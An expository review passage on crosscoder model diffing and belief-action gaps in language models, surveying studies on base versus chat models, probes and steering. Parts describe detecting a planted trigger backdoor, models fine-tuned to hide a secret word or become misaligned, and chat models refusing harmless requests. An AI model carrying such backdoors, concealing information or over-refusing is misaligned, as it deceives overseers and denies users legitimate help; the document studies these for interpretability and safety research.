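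A fair comparison would give every agent the same learning method, network design and starting weights, and test them all on the same situations. It would also have to separate the effect of goals from the effect of experience, because agents with different goals go to different places and so learn from different data. Value-based methods that can learn from stored experience might solve this, since two agents could learn from the same recorded trips with different rewards attached.

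If the capacity argument is right, agents with different rewards in this experiment should differ more in what they represent than agents that share a reward and differ only in their random starting weights. The difference should mainly concern facts that only one of the goals requires, and it should grow as the networks get smaller.

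## Features shared between models that behave differently

Language models can partly substitute for that experiment, because developers routinely train an existing network further for a different purpose. A base model has learned only to continue text. Chat-tuning turns it into a model that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. The two models share a design and much of their training, but they respond to users very differently.

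A crosscoder, the two-model version of the sparse autoencoder, compares the models feature by feature, so researchers can ask which features they share. A similarity score such as CKA would give only one number for the whole layer.

### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. It has four steps.

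1. The researcher runs the same text through both models and records their activations at one layer, h_base and h_chat.
2. An encoder converts the two vectors together into a single list of weights, most of them zero. The weight of feature j is f_j = max(0, u_j·h_base + v_j·h_chat + b_j), where u_j, v_j and b_j are learned.
3. Each model has its own decoder, which gives every feature a direction in that model's activation space. The two decoders reconstruct the activations from the same weights: h_base ≈ Σ f_j d_j^base and h_chat ≈ Σ f_j d_j^chat, plus a constant for each model.
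4. Training reduces both reconstruction errors while keeping the weights sparse.

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations, its base decoder has nothing to contribute and its length can fall to zero. The relative decoder norm uses this to sort the features. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, calculate it as

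Δ_j = ½ × (1 + (‖d_j^chat‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^chat‖, ‖d_j^base‖)).

A feature is classified as base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9.

Suppose a delivery company retrains a robot to be more punctual, and a crosscoder compares the robot's network before and after retraining. On one picture, two features have nonzero weights.

| Feature | Weight | Decoder before | Decoder after | Δ |
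|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 3 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.5 |
| Running late | 1 | (0, 0.1) | (0, 2) | 0.975 |

The reconstructed activations are 3 × (2, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.1) = (6, 0.1) before retraining and (6, 2) after it. "Ice" counts as shared and "running late" as exclusive to the retrained robot. Because Δ compares only lengths, "ice" would still score 0.5 if its decoder after retraining were (0, 2), at a right angle to the one before. Researchers therefore also check whether a shared feature's two decoders point in similar directions.

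### Base and chat models

Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model from Anthropic, with that of its base model. Minder and colleagues did the same for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using two crosscoders that enforce sparsity in different ways (L1 and BatchTopK). They also analysed a smaller crosscoder that Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) had trained on the same Gemma models for *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper*.

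| Models and crosscoder | Total features | Base-only | Shared | Chat-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,000,000 | 4,000–5,000 | about 99% | 4,000–5,000 |
| Gemma, smaller crosscoder | 16,384 | 98 | 14,652 | 265 |
| Gemma, L1 | 73,728 | 1,437 | 53,569 | 3,176 |
| Gemma, BatchTopK | 73,728 | 5 | 62,373 | 134 |

(The ranges for Δ leave gaps, so the Gemma rows don't add up to their totals.)

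In every comparison, most features are shared, although the models behave very differently. The number of chat-only features evidently depends on the crosscoder as well as the models, since it ranges from 134 to 3,176 for the same two Gemma models at the same layer. It may also depend on the text. Kissane and colleagues did not use Gemma's official chat format because it often broke the base model. Minder and colleagues suggest that this and the smaller dictionary could explain why Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder has few chat-only features.

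The 134 chat-only features from the BatchTopK crosscoder are mostly easy to interpret. Some respond when a user states something false, leaves out necessary information, or asks for a summary or a particular length of answer. One responds to personal questions, with an activation of 57.1 for "When were you scared?" and 15.7 for "When are people scared?" Several concern refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions such as bomb-making, while another responds to a hostile remark about French people but not to the bomb question. These features might represent the harm or the decision to refuse, since a model can represent the two along separate directions. About 40% of the chat-only features respond mainly to the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies.

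The results for Claude were less clear. Lindsey and colleagues could not immediately make sense of most of the features exclusive to one model, though they could interpret some, and they describe the work as preliminary.

### Shared features that look exclusive

Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in the L1 crosscoder are not really exclusive to the chat model. The error comes from the penalty that this crosscoder uses to keep its weights sparse,

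λ Σ f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖),

which makes every unit of decoder length costly.

Suppose a feature has weight 1, and its true contribution has length 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. Its Δ should be 0.85, which is below the 0.9 needed to count as chat-only. With λ = 0.8 and squared reconstruction error, a base decoder of length d adds (0.3 − d)² + 0.8d to the loss, which is lowest at d = 0. A chat decoder of length d adds (1 − d)² + 0.8d, which is lowest at d = 0.6. The feature therefore gets a Δ of 1, although the base model has it too. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

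A crosscoder can also split a shared feature in two, a problem called latent decoupling. If the shared feature has weight 1 and a decoder of length 1 in each model, its penalty is 2λ. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that always occur together can reconstruct the same activations with the same total penalty, so training doesn't favour the single shared feature.

The proposed correction, BatchTopK, drops the length penalty. It scales the weights by decoder length, keeps only the largest across a batch of texts, and sets the others to zero. Short decoders no longer have an advantage, and splitting a feature uses two of the limited number of nonzero weights instead of one.

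To check the results, Minder and colleagues measured how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's activations. They looked for the multiple β of the feature's chat direction that best fits those activations,

β_base = argmin_β Σ ‖β f_j d_j^chat − h_base‖²,

where the sum runs over many texts. They then divided β_base by the corresponding value for the chat model. In a simple case where a concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, β is that strength multiplied by the share of the feature's active inputs on which the concept is present. If the concept is present on all of those inputs in the chat model and on 70% of them in the base model, at equal strength, the ratio is 0.7. Minder and colleagues counted a feature as falsely exclusive if its ratio exceeded 0.6.

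The test covered three chat-tuned models and two models with narrower fine-tuning, one for medicine and one for reasoning. Each cell gives the number of false cases among all features the crosscoder classified as exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

| Fine-tuned model | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 2,132 of 3,176 (67.1%) | 1 of 134 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 1,210 of 2,442 (49.5%) | 13 of 97 (13.4%) |
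| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,071 of 1,844 (58.1%) | 2 of 17 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 235 of 246 (95.5%) | 0 of 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 58 of 59 (98.3%) | 0 of 0 |

BatchTopK clearly helps with the chat models. For the two narrowly fine-tuned models, its perfect record means little because it classified no features as exclusive. A count of zero exclusive features can also be misleading, because in the medical comparison 13 BatchTopK features were candidates, with a ratio below 0.2, but did not reach the required Δ of 0.9.

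### Exclusive features that go missing

A crosscoder must reconstruct two models with a limited number of features, which favours shared features over exclusive ones. This bias hides some exclusive features but also prevents many false ones. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, displaces an exclusive feature that reduces it by 1.0 in only one model. BatchTopK has the same bias. When Minder and colleagues removed it by selecting features for each model separately, the number of chat-only features rose, but more of them were split shared features, and the number of truly chat-specific ones did not increase.

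In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reproduced the effect of limited capacity with synthetic activations. When a dictionary had far more features than there were true concepts, features exclusive to one model were active about as often as shared features. With a smaller dictionary, the exclusive features became active more often. They explain that an exclusive feature must then account for more of one model's activity to be worth including, so it combines unrelated concepts. In crosscoders for real models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and were often hard to interpret.

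One remedy was to reserve about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared content and reduce the sparsity penalty on them. The remaining features then had less shared content to represent, and those exclusive to one model became easier to interpret. In a test on a model with a planted trigger that makes it repeat a hateful phrase, about 90% of the exclusive features were related to the trigger or the phrase.

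In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divided the crosscoder's features into three groups before training. One group can reconstruct only the first model's activations, another can reconstruct only the second's, and the third is shared. On synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model, this crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than earlier designs, especially when the dictionary was small, but it usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the false positives because they want to find possible safety problems, and a later check can remove false alarms.

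With this design, researchers choose the number of exclusive features in advance, so that number is no longer a finding. Jiralerspong and Bricken set the exclusive share at 5% for their main comparisons, and most of those features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The method also worked poorly in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models.

The bias towards sharing matters most for narrow fine-tuning, which may change a model's activations only slightly while changing its behaviour a lot. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore train a crosscoder to reconstruct the difference between the two models' activations as well as the activations themselves. The extra term in the loss is

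‖(h_tuned − h_base) − Σ f_j (d_j^tuned − d_j^base)‖²,

where the sum leaves out a group of features reserved for shared content. Part of the training text consists of answers that the two models wrote to ordinary prompts, with each answer run through both models. This makes small but systematic differences easier to detect.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Some had learned false facts, one had learned to hide a secret word while giving hints about it, and others had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow harmful data. The researchers steered each model with the three non-shared features that had the most extreme relative decoder norms. They report that this reliably changed the relevant behaviour, and that earlier crosscoders did not find features with comparable effects. They also report that a method using activation differences without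 a dictionary did about as well. Reconstruction quality stayed within one or two percentage points of a standard crosscoder's. Near-total overlap in features therefore doesn't rule out a small difference with a large effect on behaviour.

### Three claims about a shared feature

"Both models have this feature" can mean that

- a direction for the feature exists in both models,
- the feature is active on the same inputs in both models, or
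- the feature has the same effect on the output of both models.

A relative decoder norm near 0.5 is evidence that the feature exists in both models. It is weaker evidence about when the feature is active, because a crosscoder gives each feature one weight per input, shared by both models. Suppose a feature always has length 2 in the chat model. In the base model, it might have length 1 on every input, or length 2 on half of the inputs and 0 on the others. In both cases the best single base decoder has length 1, so the relative decoder norm is 0.75. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs.

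Some evidence suggests that the same direction can be active on different inputs in different models. Among the exclusive features in the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only and a base-only feature had almost the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9). Some pairs were often active together, as expected if they were shared features split in two. But in 60% of the 109 pairs, the two features were mainly active in different contexts, and in some they were almost never active together. The two models seem to encode these concepts in the same way but use them on different occasions.

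A feature can have the same direction in two models and be active on the same inputs, but affect their behavior differently. Agents A and B both store a situation's hazard and value unchanged, so a crosscoder could give "hazard" identical decoders in both, with a Δ of 0.5 and a cosine similarity of 1. But if a researcher raises the stored hazard from 0 to 1 in the safe and valuable situation, A stops acting and B doesn't, because A's readout gives the hazard four times as much weight as B's does. A crosscoder trained on that layer can't detect this difference because it isn't trained on the readouts.

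Lindsey and colleagues found that almost all features shared between the base and chat models had closely aligned decoder directions. They took this to suggest that these features represent the same concept and perform the same function in both models. Alignment is much better evidence for the same concept than for the same function, because chat-tuning can also change the later layers, so the same direction could have different effects in the two models. A few thousand shared features had unrelated or even opposed directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the chat model uses these old concepts in new ways, but they did not test this. Different directions don't prove different effects either, because the later layers may have changed to match them.

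Alignment also varies with the type of crosscoder. Minder and colleagues found that 90% of the shared features in an L1 crosscoder had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 61% in a BatchTopK crosscoder. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether crosscoder features reflect real differences in how models process information or only superficial differences in representation.

### Evidence from interventions

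To find out whether a shared feature has the same effect in two models, a researcher has to change it in both and compare the outputs. Jiralerspong and Bricken came closest to this, using two models of different designs, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They started with directions, found without the crosscoder, that make Llama sycophantic, evil or prone to making things up. For each direction, they found the shared features whose Llama decoders were most similar to it and averaged those features' Qwen decoders, weighted by similarity. Adding the resulting sycophancy direction to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way as Llama.

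The crosscoder had therefore matched directions that have similar effects in two separately trained models. None of Llama's individual features was close to the original directions (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so the crosscoder had not just learned a single "sycophancy" feature. But the test covered only a combination of features and a broad style of response, so the individual features could still have different effects in the two models, and the combined effect could be stronger in one model than in the other.

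In their main intervention, which addresses a different question, Minder and colleagues ran the base model up to the middle layer, added chat features to its activations, and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. They then measured the KL divergence between the output probabilities and the chat model's own. Replacing the crosscoder's whole reconstruction of the base activations with its reconstruction of the chat activations reduced this divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens they measured.

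Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ, adding the half with the higher values reduced the early gap by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by only 6%. So with BatchTopK, unlike with L1, a high relative decoder norm identifies features that matter for chat behaviour.

However, the dictionary misses much of what separates the models. Over full responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. The experiment also used only the chat model's later layers, so it shows what different activations do in the same layers. Testing the claim about equal effects requires putting the same change through both models' later layers.

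According to Kassem and colleagues, earlier work on misaligned models found that directions that can control the misaligned behaviour exist in both the base and the fine-tuned model, but become reliably active only after fine-tuning. The presence of such a direction in the base model would therefore be a poor guide to how that model normally behaves.

Steering also helps show what an exclusive feature means. Jiralerspong and Bricken found one in Qwen that controls agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions. Strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it made Qwen answer more truthfully where it would normally have refused to reply. A feature in Llama similarly influenced claims of American superiority. In tests on 30 prompts per feature, steering strongly affected the model that had the feature and hardly affected the other.

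Llama lacks a direction that corresponds linearly to Qwen's and has the same influence on its output. This is good evidence that the two models work differently, but not that they contain different information. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that Llama may still fully represent the Party's positions without such a direction.

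## Representing a fact and acting on it

The Llama example suggests that a model may contain information that has little influence on its output. In 2026, several research groups reported language models whose activations contained a fact that their actions did not reflect. Researchers call this a belief-action gap or a knowing-doing gap. If these reports are right, an agent that acts wrongly may still have registered the relevant fact. But the studies establish different things, because a model can "have" a fact in more than one sense.

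### Readable, used and reflected

For a fact such as "there is ice on the path", three conditions need to be kept apart.

- The fact is readable if a probe trained on the activations can predict it in new situations.
- The network uses the fact if its later layers depend on whatever carries the fact, so that changing this part of the activations changes the output scores.
- The action reflects the fact if the agent acts differently when the fact holds and when it doesn't, in the way its task requires.

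Each condition can hold without the next. Robots F, G and H below all store the number Z, which is 1 on ice and 0 on clear ground. Robot G is the earlier robot that stores Z but never stops. The three robots score "stop" differently, but "drive on" always scores 0, and each robot takes the action with the higher score.

| Robot | Score for "stop" | On clear ground | On ice | Readable | Used | Reflected |
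|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes | no | no |
| G | Z − 2 | −2 | −1 | yes | yes | no |
| H | 2Z − 1 | −1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |

F and G never stop, so nobody could tell them apart by watching, but they need different repairs. If an engineer adds 1.5 to G's score for "stop", the score becomes −0.5 on clear ground and 0.5 on ice, and G stops only on ice. Adding a constant to F's score can't repair it, because F would stop either everywhere or nowhere.

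A single correct action doesn't show that the action reflects the fact, because a robot that stops on every surface also stops on ice. Testing the third condition therefore requires comparing the agent's actions across situations. Testing the second requires an intervention, and a probe can establish only the first.

### Hazards that a triage model misses

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 short patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open language model from Alibaba. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous and 256 benign. The model answered in its own words, and a program searched the answers for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor". By this count, the model caught 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%. A linear probe on the model's activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

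Basu and colleagues subtract one figure from the other and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions, but the two figures measure different things. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the probe ranks the cases, without any threshold for raising an alarm. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The 45.1% is the share of hazards caught at one particular threshold, the one implicit in the model's answers. A nurse who ranked every hazardous case above every benign one would have an AUROC of 100%. If she then called a doctor only for the top 40 cases, she would catch 28% of the hazards.

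Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified about 96% of the cases correctly, while the model answered 281 of 400 cases (70%) correctly. Some of the 26-point difference comes from the keyword search, which did not match the model's frequent advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". A refined search raised the share of hazards caught from 45.1% to 72.9%.

It is also unclear whether the probe detected medical danger. Its AUROC was 0.96 at the first layer, where the activations reflect little more than the words in the text. The cases also came from two sources. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real messages from patient encounters. Classifying cases by source alone would be right 80% of the time and give an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe did better, but part of its success may come from differences in style between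 the sources.

The interventions had mixed results. Basu and colleagues took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features most strongly associated with hazards and set them to their typical values in the cases the model had caught. This changed none of the 144 detections. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated. The intervention may also have been too small, since about 1,455 features were active on an average token.

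Adding the direction from the average activations of missed hazards to those of caught hazards worked better. At high strength, it corrected 19 of the 79 misses and turned 4 of the 65 correct detections into misses. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected five misses and caused five new ones, much like a random direction. So changing activations along this direction can influence the answer. But the direction was only partly aligned with the one that separates hazardous from benign cases (a cosine similarity of 0.50), and may represent the decision to raise an alarm as much as the hazard.

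### Harmfulness and refusal

The same ambiguity affects the refusal direction described earlier, which could represent the harm in a request, the refusal or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, resolved this by examining harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused.

They recorded the activations of three open chat models at two positions. One was the last token of the user's request. The other was the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. At each position, they averaged the activations over refused harmful requests and over answered harmless ones. They then scored the unusual cases by

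s = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_answered harmless),

where h is the activation vector for a request, the μ's are the two averages, and cos is cosine similarity. A positive score means that the request is closer to the refused harmful ones.

At the end of the request, the unusual cases mostly grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests were on the harmful side even when the model went on to answer them, and harmless requests were on the harmless side even when it went on to refuse. At the end of the prompt, the pattern reversed and the cases grouped by what the model did. So when a chat model refuses a harmless request, its activations may still represent the request as harmless a few tokens earlier. (The scores are averages, so individual requests may not fit the pattern.)

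Zhao and colleagues then separated the two by intervention. They took a harmless request, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room, and added a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations tended to change the answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction tended to leave it at "No". If the refusal direction also represented harm, it should have pushed the answer towards yes too.

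This is good evidence that the two directions have different effects. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of the request unchanged, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. The direction could have produced that word regardless of the model's assessment.

Adding the harmfulness direction also made the model more likely to refuse ordinary requests. Its representation of harm therefore seems to affect whether it refuses, although its response does not always match that representation. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to testing all three conditions for the same fact.

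### Needing a tool and calling it

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied whether models call a calculator or a search engine when they need one. Whether a model needs a tool depends on what it can do alone, so four open models first answered every question ten times without tools. If a model got a question wrong at least once, the researchers counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it.

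The models' tool use did not match their need for a tool in 26.5% to 54.0% of the 4,000 arithmetic problems, depending on the model, and in 30.8% to 41.8% of the 817 factual questions. The published counts for arithmetic also include how often each model called the calculator when it needed it and when it did not.

| Model | Calls when needed | Calls when not needed | Need and action disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
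| Qwen3 8B | 75.8% | 44.6% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 30.3% | 15.2% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.1% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.2% | 31.3% | 54.0% |

The first three models called the calculator up to twice as often when they needed it as when they didn't, so their actions partly reflected the need. The smallest Llama model called the calculator less often when it needed it than when it didn't.

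Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a tool was necessary and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both could work on new problems, although necessity was harder to predict for factual questions. The probes' weights give two directions, w_need and w_call. These were partly aligned in some middle layers, mainly in the Qwen models on arithmetic, but nearly orthogonal at the last token in the late layers, from which the network computes its next word. In a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, their cosine similarity there was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions.

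If a researcher adds an amount ε of the need direction to the activations h, the score from the call probe becomes

w_call·(h + ε w_need) = w_call·h + ε (w_call·w_need).

If the directions are orthogonal, the last term is zero, so strengthening "a tool is needed" does not strengthen "call the tool", at least as these two probes measure them.

This geometry is not enough to support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that it explains why the models fail to act on their need for a tool. Two directions chosen at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal. Need and action often disagreed in these data, so probes for them would point in different directions anyway. The need may also have influenced the action in earlier layers, where the two directions were partly aligned.

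They also traced individual questions in two of the models and found that most disagreements arose after the need probe had classified the question correctly. But they had trained that probe to predict the actual need, so it made few mistakes by design, which tends to attribute errors to the step from need to action. The probe may also rely on something simpler than an assessment of the model's own ability, such as the length of a sum, since longer sums are harder. Cheng and colleagues note that the difficulty of an arithmetic problem is visible in the expression itself.

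Steering along the call direction corrected between 66% and 100% of the wrong decisions, depending on the model, the task and the type of error, so the network uses something along that direction. Cheng and colleagues did not steer along the need direction, and they describe the evidence about it as correlational. They did use the need probe to override the model's decision by forcing or blocking the call. For Qwen3 8B, this reduced disagreement on new arithmetic problems from 41.6% to 9.4%. The activations therefore contained enough information for much better decisions, but an external controller had to make them.

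### Beliefs about an opponent

In a game, researchers can calculate which action a belief supports. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play three kinds of game with hidden information. In the simplest, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose between actions A and B. The model receives the payoffs and all previous moves, but has to infer how likely the opponent is to play each action. The others are a poker variant and a party game in which one player does not know the secret word.

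Sobotka and colleagues found failures at two points, one of them between what the model observed and what it believed. Linear probes could predict hidden facts, such as the opponent's strategy or private card, from activations recorded just before the model chose its action. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the model's own answers to direct questions. But beliefs that required several steps of reasoning were less reliable. Probes on the larger models identified which of two types of opponent the model faced more than 75% of the time when this took one step, but less than 65% when it took two. The decoded beliefs also tracked new evidence less closely as a game went on.

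The other failure was between belief and action. Suppose a model believes that its opponent will play A with probability 0.7. Playing A pays 4 against A and 9 against B, and playing B pays 8 against A and 2 against B. The expected payoffs are

A: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5
B: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2

so the belief supports playing B. Sobotka and colleagues did this calculation with the beliefs they decoded from the activations. In about 95% of games, the supported action had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play.

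This percentage is a poor measure of the size of the loss, since a model that plays the better action 99% of the time still falls slightly short of one that always plays it. But the conclusion also held when the researchers considered only each model's most probable action, and the losses were large. Llama 3.1 70B's actual play closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play, and its decoded beliefs would have allowed 96.2% of the possible improvement over that play.

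Part of the problem was Llama 3.1's bias toward the letter A. When A was the better action, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was better, the probability of B was much lower and varied widely. When the researchers swapped the labels, the bias stayed with the letter A rather than with the first option in the list.

Steering a model's belief about its opponent's strategy moved its play in the expected direction in around 70% of trials of the simple game, where chance is 50%. In poker, steering gpt-oss did no better than chance. So the models use the decoded direction, but only weakly. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed their play much more, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. A model may not work out the best reply even when it is told the belief.

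An action can also reflect a fact that a probe can't read. The larger models chose the best reply more often when identifying the opponent's type took three steps than in the easier versions, even though probes read the type least accurately in the three-step version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models responded directly to the payoffs and past moves without representing the type.

The gap may also be smaller in more capable models. It largely disappeared for GPT-5.4 mini in games with two actions, but not in games with three. GPT-5.4 mini is an OpenAI model whose activations outsiders can't inspect.

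### Before and after reasoning

Current models often write out a chain of reasoning before they act, where they can turn a fact into a decision. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between belief and action before and after this reasoning. Their agent, gpt-oss 20B, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid. For each of 3,194 decisions, they used probes to produce a probability q(s) for every possible state s of the grid, where a state includes the agent's position and whether it has the key. They used a second model to infer from the agent's choices how much it valued each state.

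Okcu and colleagues define the belief-action gap as the value the agent loses by not taking the best action for its decoded belief:

R = max_a Σ q(s) V(s, a) − Σ q(s) V(s, a*),

where a* is the action it took and V(s, a) is the inferred value of the state that action a leads to. The gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. Yet the decoded belief became less precise. Its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rose from 1.494 to 2.085. In states that the probes had not seen in training, they could tell whether the agent had the key 100% of the time before reasoning and 89.5% of the time after it. For the agent's exact position, the figures were 34.8% and 13.1%.

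Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. But a less precise belief can by itself shrink the gap between belief and action. Suppose moving left is worth 1 in state X and 0 in state Y, moving right is worth 0 in X and 1 in Y, and the agent moves right. If the decoded belief assigns X a probability of 1, the gap is 1. If it assigns X and Y equal probability, both moves have an expected value of 0.5 and the gap is 0, even though the agent made the same move.

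The inferred values also introduce error. On new states, they predicted only 29.2% of the agent's choices before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for a random guess among four moves. So I would treat the narrowing as suggestive.

The lower precision doesn't show that the agent had lost the information about its location. The probes were applied to the last three tokens of the prompt before the agent reasoned, and to the last three tokens of the reasoning afterwards. The agent could still access the description of the grid through the stored states at earlier positions. The last few tokens may just have carried more information about the next move.

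Other results are consistent with the idea that a model can change its chosen action without changing its beliefs. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and queried its preferred move and its beliefs about the grid. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether any of six reported facts was correct. In three decisions where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly identified the way as blocked when queried. But these reports came from separate queries, which may have elicited information that the model did not use in the original decision.

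### Does the network use what the probe finds?

A probe is not part of the network, so a sceptic can say that what these researchers call the model's belief is their inference from its activations.

Sobotka and colleagues reply that the network can easily access the information, since every later component that reads the activations begins by computing weighted sums of them, as a linear probe does. They also found that a linear predictor working directly from the moves and payoffs in the prompt did much worse than the probe at some tasks, such as identifying the type of opponent, so the network must have done some of the inference itself. Their calculation of lost payoffs holds whether or not the network uses the direction that the probe found.

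This is a good answer to the claim that the models lacked the information, but it doesn't show that they used it. Robot F could also read Z with a single weighted sum, but its weight for Z is zero. I would want evidence that an agent uses information before saying that it knows something it fails to act on. So far that evidence is fairly strong for harmfulness, weak for opponents' strategies, and missing for whether a tool is needed.

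Weak effects from editing activations are hard to interpret, however. In the grid world, adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random direction. Replacing all the activations at one layer over the last 12 tokens of reasoning redirected only 20.8% of decisions. But adding one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct changed its preference in most cases, even when it had been almost certain. The network may combine the edited activations with the same information from other positions and layers, and Okcu and colleagues do not infer that it ignores them.

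### Verdicts in the output scores

Another objection is that the network does use the information, but researchers have looked for the failure in the wrong place. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems and asked it whether each conclusion followed from a list of premises. In half of them, a single change of meaning made the conclusion invalid. The model answered "YES" every time and so scored exactly 50%. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on types of argument that were not in the probe's training data.

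In this case, the fact reached the model's output scores, but the threshold was in the wrong place, as with robot G. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the model's score for "NO" from its score for "YES". This margin tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887, but it was positive in every problem, so the answer was always "YES".

Villuri and colleagues used the same kind of repair, subtracting one constant from the margin. They always fitted the constant on types of argument other than the one being tested. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, closing roughly three quarters of the gap to the probe's accuracy of about 90%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. It moved the average margin close to zero, largely preserved the ranking and raised accuracy to 82%.

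Word choice does not explain the probe's success here, though it might in triage. The probe's AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.60 in the first few layers and reached about 0.95 by layer 16. The probe also did well on invalid conclusions that used almost the same words as the valid ones.

The objection has a practical consequence, because anyone who can see a model's output scores can detect this kind of failure without examining its activations. Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to distinguish three cases. If the margin ranks the answers well, the threshold is wrong. If the probe does well and the margin is at chance, the output conceals the fact. If both do badly, the model probably doesn't have the fact in a form that a linear probe can read. ("Conceals" implies no intention here, and models trained to answer falsely in some contexts are a separate matter.)

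| Task | AUROC of probe | AUROC of output margin |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.964 | 0.887 |
| Logic, Qwen3 8B | 0.989 | 0.980 |
| Maze, short paths | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Maze, long paths | 0.58 | 0.54 |

A misplaced threshold might also account for part of the other gaps. Qwen3 8B called the calculator too readily, but still more often when it needed it, so a stricter threshold could help. The preference for the letter A could similarly be offset, because it gives one answer a constant advantage. But shifting the threshold is unlikely to help Llama 3.2 3B, which called the calculator less often when it needed it. In triage, the model wrote its answers freely, so there is no single margin to correct.

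The objection is weakest for the maze results. The model read a list of moves and judged whether a stated end position was correct, and nothing about the wrong positions themselves gave them away. On short paths, the probe ranked the answers better than the margin did, so some of the information the probe could read had not reached the output scores, and moving a threshold can't recover it. On long paths, the probe did little better than chance, so the model probably gave wrong answers there because it did not represent where the path ended.

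## One system under different instructions or roles

Moving a threshold changes a model's answers without changing how it represents the question. A new instruction might do the same, or it might change that representation too. The cleanest test is to give one network two different instructions. The weights stay the same, so by the determinism argument any difference in behaviour beyond chance must come from a difference in the total state. Researchers can then check whether that difference includes a change in how the network represents the situation.

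Whether a transformer language model represents a situation the same way under different instructions depends partly on whether the instruction comes before or after the description. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so later text can't affect what the model has already computed. If a prompt describes an icy path and then adds either "arrive on time" or "take no risks", the stored keys and values for the description are the same in both runs. If the instruction comes first, as a system prompt does, it can affect everything the model computes about the path, so this order is the more informative test of whether the two runs share a representation.

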